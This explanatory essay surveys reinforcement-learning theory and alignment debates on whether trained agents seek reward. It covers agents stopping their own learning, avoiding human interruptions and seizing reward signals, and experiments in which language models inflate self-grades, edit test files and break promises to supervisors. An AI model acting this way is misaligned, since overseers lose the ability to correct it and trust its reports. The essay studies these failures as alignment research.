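| Ignorant | The current one | Current | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The current one | Future | Avoids harmful changes |

For the realistic agent, the value of an action a after a history h is

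Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γ V(h′, π′)]

where h′ is the history one step later, u is the current utility function and π′ is the policy that the action installs. V(h′, π′) is the expected discounted utility from then on if π′ is in charge, still measured by u. The ignorant agent uses its current policy in place of π′, so it cannot tell a harmless modification from one that wrecks it.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess program that has a bug in its text interface, so that a certain command changes the program's utility function to one that always returns 1. A hedonistic agent gives the command, because every future then gets the maximum score. A realistic agent does not, because its future self would no longer try to win and would score badly by the current function. They proved that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy keeps acting optimally by its original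 utility function, at least in the situations it actually meets. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains a similar result for agents that modify themselves only for a strict gain. The newer proof also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

In this model, ordinary Q-learning updates do not count as self-modification. Q-learning is one fixed rule for turning a history of experience into an action, even though its choice in a given state changes as the history grows. An agent that set its learning rate to zero would be modifying itself, because its new rule would not use any further experience.

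Whether a realistic agent would stop its own learning depends on what the learning changes. The agent has no reason to give up learning that only improves its predictions. But if learning changes its utility function, Everitt and colleagues conclude that the agent will want to turn itself into one that does not learn. They add that it may remove its own exploration, since random actions usually lower expected utility. A planner could therefore have reasons to break both requirements of the Q-learning theorem, continued learning and continued exploration.

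The model assumes that the agent can make any modification at any time and knows exactly what each one will do. Everitt and colleagues call relaxing the second assumption an important next step. Present-day agents that learn from trial and error would have to discover what their modifications do, and a Q-learning robot is closer to the paper's ignorant agent than to its realistic one.

Another proposal is to let an agent modify itself only when it can prove that the change is safe. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, found this hard to specify. If the agent's rules for reasoning about its successors are too powerful, they can be inconsistent, and the agent may accept obviously bad changes. If the rules are too weak, it cannot accept even obviously good ones. For the learning rate alone, it would be enough to use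 a much simpler safeguard, a program that the agent cannot alter and that could keep every rate within a range such as 0.5/(n + 1) to 2/(n + 1).

### Slower ways to stop learning

An agent can also avoid the situations in which it learns. Suppose a robot updates its table only when it uploads its log at a docking station. If it docks only a finite number of times, its learning rates have a finite sum, just as if it had pressed the switch. A Q-learning robot might come to avoid the station because uploading takes time it could use to earn reward. But as long as it keeps exploring, it will still dock now and then, and the theorem can still apply.

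A policy-gradient method can almost stop learning while its learning rate stays the same. If a softmax policy has two actions whose parameters differ by 20, the agent tries the less likely one about once in 485 million steps, or once in 56 days at 100 steps a second. The exact gradient is about two billionths of the difference between the two rewards. The proof of almost sure convergence for softmax bandits still applies, since it holds at any constant learning rate, but the agent may not run long enough to benefit.

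Some automatic ways of setting the rate do no harm. Suppose an agent chooses each rate to make its expected squared error as small as possible after the next update. If that error is now v and the noise in a target has variance σ², an update with rate α changes it to

(1 − α)² v + α²σ²

which is smallest when α = v / (v + σ²). For a fixed target, applying this rule repeatedly gives a rate of 1/(n + σ²/v₀) at the nth update, where v₀ is the expected squared error at the start. These rates satisfy both Robbins-Monro conditions.

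An overconfident agent learns slowly under the same rule. If it wrongly believes that v₀ is 0.01 when σ² is 100, its rates are 1/(n + 10,000), and it takes 10,000 updates to halve its real error. If it is certain from the start that its estimate is exact, its rate is always zero and its error never shrinks.

Some language models can already choose settings for their own training. In SEAL, a system from 2025, a model writes data for its own fine-tuning and can specify settings such as the learning rate. An outer training loop rewards it according to how well the updated model performs. A learning rate of zero would leave the model unchanged, so the reward would favour that choice only if most of the available updates made the model worse. The researchers choose the outer loop's own training settings.

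### When people override the agent's actions

A person who temporarily takes control of a robot changes its experience but not its learning rate. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) shows when Q-learning can still find the optimal policy despite such interruptions. An agent is safely interruptible if the policy it would follow without further interruptions becomes optimal for the original task. Such an agent does not learn to prevent interruptions or to seek them.

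The theorem assumes a finite communicating MDP, bounded rewards and learning rates that meet the Robbins-Monro conditions. The agent's own policy must become greedy in the limit, and the agent must visit every state-action pair infinitely often, even with interruptions. This last condition rules out a stop button that always works, because if people interrupt the agent every time it enters some state, it may never try the other actions there.

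Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the agent ignore some interruptions, with a probability that shrinks to zero. One schedule that works uses two constants c and c′, each greater than 0 and at most 1. On the nth visit to a state, the agent ignores an interruption with probability c′/√n. When it is free to act, it chooses at random with probability c/√n. If people always press the button in that state, the agent makes a free random choice with probability cc′/n, and these probabilities sum to infinity.

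With both constants equal to 1, the agent ignores the 100th press with probability 10% and the 10,000th with probability 1%. Over the first 10,000 presses it ignores about 199. Reducing c′ to 0.01 cuts this to about two, but it also cuts the expected number of free random choices in the first million visits from 14 to 0.14. The theorem guarantees the same limit in both cases, but the more reliable button makes learning about that state a hundred times slower.

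Q-learning tolerates interruptions because its targets do not depend on the agent's next action, whereas SARSA's targets do, even when somebody forced that action. Orseau and Armstrong give an example with γ = 0.5 in which an agent can stay in one state and earn 0.9 per step, or alternate between that state and a second one and earn 1 per step. Staying is worth 1.8 and alternating is worth 2. If people interrupt the agent at least half of the time in the second state, and it earns nothing when they do, alternating is worth at most 1.75. SARSA therefore learns to stay in the first state, where nobody interrupts it. Updating as if the agent had chosen the next action itself fixes this.

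Leike and colleagues saw a similar difference between deep learning agents. On the way to a goal, their agents had to pass through a cell where they had a 50% chance of being interrupted, which left them stuck until the end of the episode. Pressing a button off the direct route disabled the interruption. A2C, a policy-gradient method with a learned critic, learned to press the button. The Q-learning agent did not, as long as it updated the value of the action actually taken rather than the one it had selected.

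Orseau and Armstrong also extended a weaker guarantee to an idealised agent that can learn to act well in any deterministic computable environment. For this agent, the probability of ignoring an interruption falls only as 1/log(t + 1), so it is still about 7% after a million steps. They left open whether all algorithms that search directly for a policy, such as policy-gradient methods, can easily be made safe in this sense.

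### When the environment responds to the policy

Interruptions don't change the consequences of each action. In an MDP, those consequences depend only on the state and the action, but other people may respond to an agent's whole policy. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*. Drivers cut in front of these cars more often once they know the cars are always careful. A test that varied a car's driving style at random from day to day would miss this effect, because other drivers would not know which style to expect.

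A simple version has two actions, holding one's ground and giving way. Let p be the probability that the car's policy holds its ground. Holding its ground pays 10p on average, because other drivers respect the car more if they expect it to be firm. Giving way pays 5 more than that, whatever p is. The average reward of the whole policy is

p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

so always holding its ground is best and earns 10.

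Bell and colleagues proved that a learner that becomes greedy with respect to accurate Q-values can converge only to a "ratifiable" policy, one whose every action is at least as good as the alternatives when other drivers expect that policy. Here, the only such policy is always giving way, which earns 5, the lowest average reward of any policy. Suitable learning rates and endless exploration do not prevent this. A car that was greedily holding its ground could go on earning 10 if it set its learning rate to zero, but if it kept learning, it would discover that giving way earns more at that point.

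In other tasks the policy never converges. Suppose an agent must hide in one of two cities from a pursuer who knows its policy and picks each city with the same probability as the agent. The agent gets a reward of 10 if the pursuer picks the other city. The only ratifiable policy, and the best one, is to choose each city with probability 1/2. An ε-greedy agent whose exploration fades puts almost all its probability on one city at any moment, so it cannot converge to an even split.

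A softmax policy can represent an even split, but an agent using one may still fail to converge to it. Bell and colleagues constructed a task with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy chooses all three equally often. Whenever a softmax agent comes close to that policy, its updates on average push it away. They proved that if the agent explores forever, uses the same learning rate for all three actions and gradually becomes greedy, its policy almost surely does not converge.

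They also simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that copies the agent's probabilities, with a win worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. The share of past games in which an ε-greedy agent had played "rock" kept rising and falling, and the swings took longer and longer. Bell and colleagues believe these shares never converge, but they have not proved it.

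## Whether the theorems show that trained agents seek reward

A real agent cannot visit every state, may destroy itself by exploring, and may be able to stop its own learning. Turner uses these obstacles against an argument about the goals of trained agents, which runs as follows:

1. A convergence theorem shows that a learning algorithm reaches a policy that maximizes expected reward.
2. A capable agent trained with that algorithm therefore has a policy close to the optimal one.
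3. In the real world, the policy that earns the most reward takes control of the reward signal, because this pays more than doing the task.
4. A capable trained agent will therefore seize the reward signal if it can.

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it collects a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. The definition concerns only the agent's choices, so a reward optimizer need not represent reward internally.

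To illustrate the argument, suppose the corridor continues to the left of A, and the tenth move left from A brings the robot to a loose cable. Touching the cable adds 1,000 to the robot's reward counter and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, going from C to the cable is worth 0.9¹¹ × 1,000, or about 314. Docking is one move away and worth 100. An optimal robot in C therefore goes to the cable instead of the charger.

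Any algorithm that converges to the optimal policy in this MDP produces a reward optimizer, so the argument holds here if step 2 holds. The argument also requires the MDP to contain the cable. If engineers trained the robot with a wall to the left of A, even a perfect table has no entries for the cells beyond the wall. The theorem then doesn't cover what the robot will do after somebody removes the wall.

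### Turner's argument

Turner's example is cocaine on the other side of the world, which the agent would find extremely rewarding. Value iteration gives a high value to the states next to the cocaine, then to the states next to those, and so on until it reaches the agent's location. After enough sweeps, the agent's policy is to travel across the world to take the cocaine. Turner argues that if convergence theorems applied to people, their learning algorithm could force them to become addicts.

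He replies that the theorems' conditions do not hold in the real world. An agent that tried every action at least once would quickly kill itself, so capable agents will not explore this way. Their algorithms will not make them try to seize the reward signal either, so he concludes that the theorems do not apply "even in spirit".

In a later comment, Turner added that an agent could set its own learning rate to zero, and that a language model will never try every sequence of tokens even once. He did not expect a cleverer proof to remove these obstacles, and he thought they ruled out finite-time guarantees as well. But he said they were not his main objection, since he would not expect the theorems to apply even if the learning-rate problem disappeared.

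His deeper reason is that reward strengthens the computations active when it is given. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a bin. The robot's network is processing information about trash at that moment, so the update strengthens the computations that recognize and collect trash. Later the robot learns that the button causes these updates. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because training has never strengthened any tendency to act to get the button pressed. A robot that aims to collect trash might even avoid pressing the button, since it could predict that the resulting updates would make it collect less.

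Turner also rejects the argument that training must produce reward optimizers because it selects agents with high reward. If a robot receives reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for seeking reward, reaching the goal and approaching red things. He adds that evolution selected people for leaving descendants but did not make that their overriding aim.

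He allows that reward may become a secondary value for some agents, as he thinks it is for many people, but he denies that it will usually be the main one.

### Exploration and planning

In the reply about exploration, Turner argues that because an agent will not try everything, it will not try seizing its reward. Whether it will try this depends on how easily it can reach the reward signal.

A corridor robot whose value table starts at zero moves at random on its first run. On a dry floor, it has a 3-in-13 chance of touching the cable before it docks. It can find the cable without exploring exhaustively, and once it does, Q-learning will begin to raise the value of going there.

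Turner considers a similar case, in which an agent hits its reward button early in training, and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent can predict what pressing it would do. Suppose engineers disconnect the cable until the robot has learned to move right from every cell. With ε fixed at 0.1, the robot then turns left on 5% of its moves and reaches the cable in about one episode in six trillion. At one episode per second, the first touch would take nearly 200,000 years on average. The convergence theorem still guarantees that the robot will eventually prefer the cable, but the guarantee has no practical importance.

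Value iteration, however, works from a model and does not explore. With the cable connected, a robot in C that plans by value iteration chooses to turn left after 12 sweeps, before it has moved. Turner's drug example therefore describes a planner, while his reply about exploration applies to learners that must sample, such as Q-learning.

A planner needs an accurate model, but it can have one without visiting every state. People know that cocaine is pleasurable without having tried it, and a language model can learn from text that overwriting a stored score changes it. Both could infer that reward is available in a state they have never visited. An agent that ranked its plans by predicted reward would then go there unless it also predicted a downside, such as lower future rewards.

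In September 2023 Turner added a note that his essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, including PPO and REINFORCE. This makes the reply about exploration more convincing, because these methods learn only from actions the agent has taken. It also means the claim no longer covers value iteration and Q-learning, the subjects of the best-known convergence theorems. Most global guarantees for policy-gradient methods require a start distribution that covers every state, so they would not show that a robot that always starts training in A finds the cable.

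Turner agrees that an agent designed to plan for reward, such as the idealised agent AIXI, would seize the reward. But he knows of no reason to think that real systems become more like AIXI as training continues.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne made a detailed case about planners in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number showing how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well: that its reward is the number on the box, or that its reward is the number the camera sees. The agent can test which is right by holding a piece of paper with a high number on it in front of the camera.

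Suppose the agent normally earns 0.5 per step, the number on the paper is 1, and γ = 0.99. If the camera hypothesis is correct, the agent gains an extra 0.5 on every step from now on, for a discounted total of 50. If it is wrong, the agent loses 0.5 once. The test is worth running if the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of more than about 1%.

This argument does not require infinite visitation or a convergence theorem, but it assumes that the agent forms hypotheses well, plans rationally under uncertainty and has no strong bias towards the first hypothesis. It also assumes that the agent plans to maximize reward, and Turner doubts that training will produce such an agent.

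The same disagreement arose over another of Turner's examples. An agent has learned to seek raspberries, which give a reward of 1, and now faces a maze containing a blueberry that gives a reward of 100. Turner argues that an agent able to predict its own updates might avoid the maze, because eating the blueberry would turn it into an agent that seeks blueberries. In the discussion below Turner's essay, Jacob Cannell objected that such an agent would also predict the larger reward and seek it.

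Each of them assumes a different way of ranking futures, and being able to plan does not determine which one an agent uses. A planner that ranks futures by predicted reward goes into the maze, while one that ranks them by the number of raspberries stays out, much as the delivery robot that valued serving the hospital had a reason to switch off its learning.

### Selection without a theorem

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, wrote the first long reply to the essay. He argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so gradient descent will usually select reward-seeking policies over time. He agreed that gradient descent does not find optimal policies, but saw no specific reason why it should fail to find reward-seeking ones.

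Christiano also thought the agent would not need unusual exploration, because reward and task completion differ in ordinary training unless the reward signal is perfect. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of a system trained on human ratings, which can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer will get the highest rating.

Such a small advantage can take effect very slowly. Suppose an agent can aim either at the task or at the grade. Aiming at the task earns 0.98 on average because the grader sometimes makes mistakes, while aiming at the grade earns 1. We can treat the two aims as actions in a softmax bandit with exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.4. If the agent starts out aiming at the grade 1% of the time, that share reaches one half after about 6,800 updates. If the share starts at one in a million, reaching one half takes more than 60 million updates.

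In this simple model, Christiano is right that selection favours aiming at the grade. But the speed of selection depends on how often the agent already aims at it, as Turner's account of reinforcement suggests. Turner had expected agents to form other goals before they had any concept of reward. He has since withdrawn that argument for language models, because pretraining teaches them about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

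Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, took a position between the two. He argued that if reward and task completion coincide in an agent's early experience, the agent may come to want either one or both. An agent that wants to complete the task may later avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Byrnes would therefore weaken Turner's claim from "the agent won't try to maximize reward" to "the agent won't necessarily" do so.

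Other critics argue that the idealization must be roughly right, because nobody would use reinforcement learning if agents did not go where engineers put the reward. Turner accepts that trained agents often reach the rewarded place but denies that this reveals how they will behave elsewhere. A robot that docks every time may be seeking the charger or the reward, and its docking record would be the same in either case until it meets the cable.

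Even Turner's restricted claim faces a further objection, which is that a model-free method can train a network that itself learns to pursue reward. Suppose one of two levers gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities occasionally swap. If REINFORCE trains a simple network with no inputs while the left lever is better, the network learns to pull left. If training stops and the probabilities then swap, the network keeps pulling left.

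A recurrent network, which has a memory, can do better if it receives its past rewards as inputs and trains through many swaps. It can learn to switch levers after a run of failures, even once its weights are fixed. Each failure quadruples the odds of a swap. If the initial chance of a swap is 1 in 500, switching becomes the better choice after five failures in a row.

REINFORCE does not plan and has no model of the levers, but the network it trained follows the reward when the reward moves. This behaviour is likely only if training rewards it and the network can observe its rewards, or something that reveals them. Turner's description of the training algorithm is therefore not enough to predict what the trained network will pursue.

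### Optimal policies and power

Some researchers study optimal policies without claiming that training reaches them. In 2021 Turner and colleagues published theorems showing that optimal policies tend to keep options open and avoid shutdown. These are among the results known as power-seeking theorems.

For example, suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room with three exits, and it stays forever in whichever of the four final states it reaches. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 per step to these states. If the discount factor is close to 1, the optimal policy shuts down in the six cases where shutdown has the highest reward and enters the room in the other 18.

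Before writing his 2022 essay, Turner defended this kind of work against Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher. Ngo objected that the optimal policy in anything like the real world would be impossibly complex and need infinite computation, so it was a poor guide to real agents. Turner replied that people often train agents with algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy. He said that anyone who thought a design was safe in practice but dangerous at the optimum should have a strong explanation for the difference.

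Turner later wrote that Ngo had been right. He now thinks the power-seeking theorems are informative about the goals an agent uses in its own planning, not about optimal policies for the reward function that trained it.

His earlier position still has some merit as engineering advice. If the optimal policy exploits the loose cable, an engineer has a reason to remove the cable, whether or not this robot would ever find it. An optimal policy can reveal a fault in the reward function, but predicting that an agent will exploit the fault requires evidence about the agent's training.

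Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises several objections that would remain even if training reached the optimum. Engineers choose reward functions deliberately, so one cannot predict their agents' behaviour from the share of all possible functions that favour avoiding shutdown. Keeping options open is also a much weaker aim than taking permanent control from humanity. Thorstad adds, much as Turner does, that the function an agent is rewarded for optimizing in training may differ from any function it learns to optimize internally.

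Turner's objections remove the support that convergence theorems seemed to give the conclusion in step 4, but they don't show that the conclusion is false. Trained agents might still seek reward because selection favours agents that do, because they learned to plan for it, or because they picked up the idea in pretraining. Finding out whether they do requires experiments.

### Training a model on its own grades

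In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) gave language models direct control over their reward. They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with REINFORCE for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: classifying film reviews, doing single-digit arithmetic and summarizing news articles in one sentence.

In one condition, the model answered and then graded its own answer, and the grade was its reward. In a second, it still graded its answer, but the reward came from an external measure of quality. In a third, it only answered, and the reward was again external.

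When Llama's own grades determined its reward on summarization, its average reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. With external reward and no self-grading, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. The models were also overconfident when their grades had no effect, but less so. On summarization, their grades then exceeded their accuracy by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grades were the reward.

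Mistral still reached an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so learning the task and exploiting the reward can go together.

Africa and Ting also proved that an optimal agent in such a setting always controls the signal. Suppose controlling the signal produces the maximum reward of 1 in every state, while honest work produces at most r on average, with r below 1. An agent that controls the signal now can do so again at the next step, so the Q-value of controlling it exceeds that of honest work by at least 1 − r.

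This proof, too, describes only an optimal policy. The experiment shows that ordinary policy-gradient training can find the exploit within a few hundred rounds. The model had to write a grade in every round, so it needed no unusual exploration to discover that high grades increased its reward. The result therefore counts against any general claim that real agents will not discover through exploration how to control their reward.

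Grade inflation is weaker evidence about what the models were pursuing, because Turner's account also predicts it. High grades came immediately before high rewards, so training reinforced them. A model could learn the habit of writing high grades and still not look for another way to raise its reward if somebody took the grading away.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) designed a test that separates following the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs, from following people. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what the grader rewards affect its behaviour.

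They take two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The first copy reads that the grader prefers one style of code and that users prefer another. The second reads the reverse. If f is the first style, the measure is

grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when users prefer f)

A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preference. The two preferences must conflict because, when the researchers described only one party's preference in early trials, models often inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing.

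To check the method, researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early to the late checkpoints. Its preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but the results were mixed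 on some others.

Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to complete the task. Some copies had read that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had read the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards task completion | Grader rewards honesty |
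|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Believing that the grader rewards task completion therefore changed its behavior little, while believing that the grader rewards honesty made it much more honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, also showed a much larger difference at the late checkpoint.

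Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained by reinforcement learning. Both had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points for Redwood's version of gpt-oss-120b, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the gap was 15 points after Redwood's training, compared with 2 for the original. The invented documents never mentioned editing test files, so the training had apparently taught the models more than that one behaviour.

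These results favour Christiano's expectation that training can strengthen the pursuit of whatever the grader rewards. Changing a model's beliefs about the grader changed its behaviour, which is stronger evidence of this pursuit than collecting a lot of reward would be. But the evidence that the pursuit grew during training comes from one run, and most of the tasks were short.

The measure is also broader than Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. A model that breaks a promise in order to finish its work chooses reward and task completion over honesty, but it does not give up the task for reward.

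### Hints, reasoning and motives

The 2026 post *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simpler test, in which the prompt hints that the model will get more reward if it disobeys its instructions and outputs an odd number. A checkpoint from late in o3's capabilities training followed the hint more often than an early checkpoint or the released version did. It did so even when the hint was written in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable, and sometimes even after a warning that people would review its reasoning.

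The released version had received safety training, which may have removed the tendency or only hidden it. The post's author thinks it is clear that the training did not completely remove it.

The motive is also disputed. One commenter argued that only a model that wants reward in the current episode would cheat so openly, since a model with a long-term plan would avoid exposing itself. The author replied that nobody can currently tell the two apart. A model with some other goal might seek reward because doing so had always worked in training, or because it expected OpenAI to release it anyway. Højmark and colleagues likewise do not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect another goal.

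A model's written reasoning does not settle whether it seeks reward. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) found that reasoning about grading and oversight increased during o3's capabilities training. The post *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* disputes the paper's reading of the transcripts. Turner points out that a model might write about "reward" because it has read that AI systems seek it, or as shorthand for doing well.

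Intervening inside a network avoids some of this ambiguity. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found an internal representation of the grader in its model Claude Fable 5. Steering the model away from this representation changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. So information about the grader was helping the model earn reward, though this does not show that reward was its main goal.

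Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce them unprompted. To count against this prediction, a system would have to choose a higher reward signal over task completion more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and try to influence the signal. It would also have to acquire this behaviour from standard reinforcement learning, without instructions or demonstrations that taught it to maximize reward.

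None of these experiments meets that standard. Africa and Ting's models did control their reward, but only through a grade they had to write in every round. The o3 checkpoints sided with the grader in many tests, but none of those tests let them choose between completing a task and raising the reward signal directly.
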